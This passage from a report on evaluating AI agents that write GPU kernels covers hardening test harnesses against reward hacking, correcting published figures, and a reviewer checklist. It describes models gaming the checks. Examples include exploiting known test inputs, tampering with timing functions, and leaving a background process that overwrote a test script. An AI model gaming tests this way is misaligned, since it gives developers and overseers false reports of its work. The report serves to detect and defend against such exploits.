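Developers can also leave the test inputs out of the prompt. *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write kernels for high-performance computing, hides both the evaluation code and the private test cases. If KernelBench's prompt had not included the input-generating code, GPT-5.5 would have had no direct way to know that the ReLU test contained only positive numbers. But hiding the input shapes as well would prevent legitimate specialization, so a reasonable compromise is to disclose the shapes but not the values.

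Hiding the harness's code is a weak defense by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved its 76% success rate on the original KernelBench harness without seeing that code.

### How long a repair lasts

The 0% attack success rate on the repaired KernelBench harness is encouraging because models stronger than the one that built the defenses failed to break them. The harness may still have flaws, however, because the hacker with access to the test code was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds, including the rounds used only to share repairs between tasks.

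The test was also less demanding for the harness than a real search would be. Gemini made 49 attacks with exploits it devised itself, and it received no scores to learn from. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, all 49 would still fail about 61% of the time, but a search through hundreds of candidates would very probably find an exploit.

Repairs that remove an entire way to exploit the harness should last longer than rules against particular code. A rule that searches for the name of one timing function misses a candidate that reaches the function another way. Running the timer in a separate process stops candidates from tampering with it, whether they call the function by name or reach it another way.

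This separation is harder for terminal tasks, which probably explains much of their weaker result. A reviewer can copy a kernel's source file to a clean machine and leave everything else behind, but in a terminal task the state of the machine is often the answer, so the tests have to run where the agent has been working. All eight published exploits in that experiment tampered with the machine. One left a background program running that waited for the test script to appear and then overwrote it. Zhong and colleagues also found a task that no test code could repair. The task requires securely overwriting a file before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

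A formal proof can protect a correctness claim even when the exploits are unknown. *LARK* fixes the theorem before anyone has seen the kernel, so an agent can't obtain a certificate by proving an easier statement. If the agent makes a mistake about the kernel, the proof fails.

Developers should keep every exploit they find and rerun them all after each change to the harness, along with a varied set of legitimate solutions. In the KernelBench experiment, one fixer noticed that the harness was rejecting legitimate programs and corrected the fault. Two rounds later, the shared repairs had reintroduced it.

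Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no technical repair protects against developers who control the harness and want a better result. The only protection is for someone else to rerun the evaluation.

### What a correction should state

Researchers who repair a harness should also correct any figures they have already published. They should explain the flaw, identify the affected results, give new figures from a rerun, and say what has happened to any released data.

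The explanation of the flaw should let other developers test their own harnesses for it. Wafer did this well with its false 104.89x speedup, explaining which memory the kernel had misused, why the tolerance let the output through and which check now catches the fault.

The correction should state how many of the published results were affected. Sakana AI referred to "a small percentage of cases" without specifying whether it meant candidates or winners. Even the exact share of winners affected can mislead without a rerun, because a few false results can account for most of a mean speedup. The rerun should use the same tasks and the same type of average as the original. If the developers also change the baseline, they should report the effects of the new baseline and the repaired harness separately.

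Released kernels need to be handled separately because other people may be training models on them or using them as examples. It is better to keep the old version with a warning, mark the false results, and publish a corrected version under a new version number. Quietly deleting the files would hide the evidence and wouldn't warn anyone who had already downloaded them. Hari and colleagues could re-examine Sakana AI's kernels a year later only because the archive was still available.

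### How withdrawn figures persist

In August 2026, a year after DeepReinforce lowered its reported average speedup for CUDA-L1 from 17.7x to 3.12x, the Hugging Face page for the paper by Li, Wang and colleagues still displayed the original abstract. The corrected average appeared further down, in a comment from the team. Anyone who read only the abstract, or used a program that collected abstracts, got an average more than five times the corrected one.

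Corrections do reach some later work. In its table of related systems, *CompoundingKernel* (2026) records the fixes to CUDA-L1 and says that Sakana AI strengthened its benchmark after its speedups proved to be exploits. That summary slightly overstates the correction, since nobody has shown that the typical gains of Sakana AI's system were false. Authors can limit both missed and overstated corrections by correcting the abstract wherever they can edit it and putting the old and new figures side by side.

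### A checklist for a new claim

A reviewer can work through these steps from cheapest to most expensive, and ask the developers for an explanation as soon as one fails:

1. Look for a newer version of the paper, a correction, and comments from people who have run the code.
2. Find the running times in milliseconds and compare the fastest with the hardware limit. Wafer's false result implied about 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, well beyond the chip's peak for 32-bit arithmetic.
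3. Check the median, the precision of both programs and the choice of baseline.
4. Read the code backwards from the line that writes the output. Look for extra streams, stored results, memory addresses used as labels and replaced functions, and turn any objection from an LLM judge into a test.
5. Run the candidate in a new process before the reference, on new inputs that include negative numbers, zeros, large values and every shape the claim covers. Repeat one input to see whether the output changes.
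6. Time a long batch of runs with an ordinary clock, waiting for the whole GPU to finish, and do the same for the fastest baseline a user could easily obtain.
7. Submit an array of zeros and a kernel that does nothing to the original harness. If either passes where it shouldn't, recheck every result from that harness.
8. Put the candidate into the complete program and measure the speedup there.
9. Have an agent attack the harness, repair what it finds, and repeat the original search.
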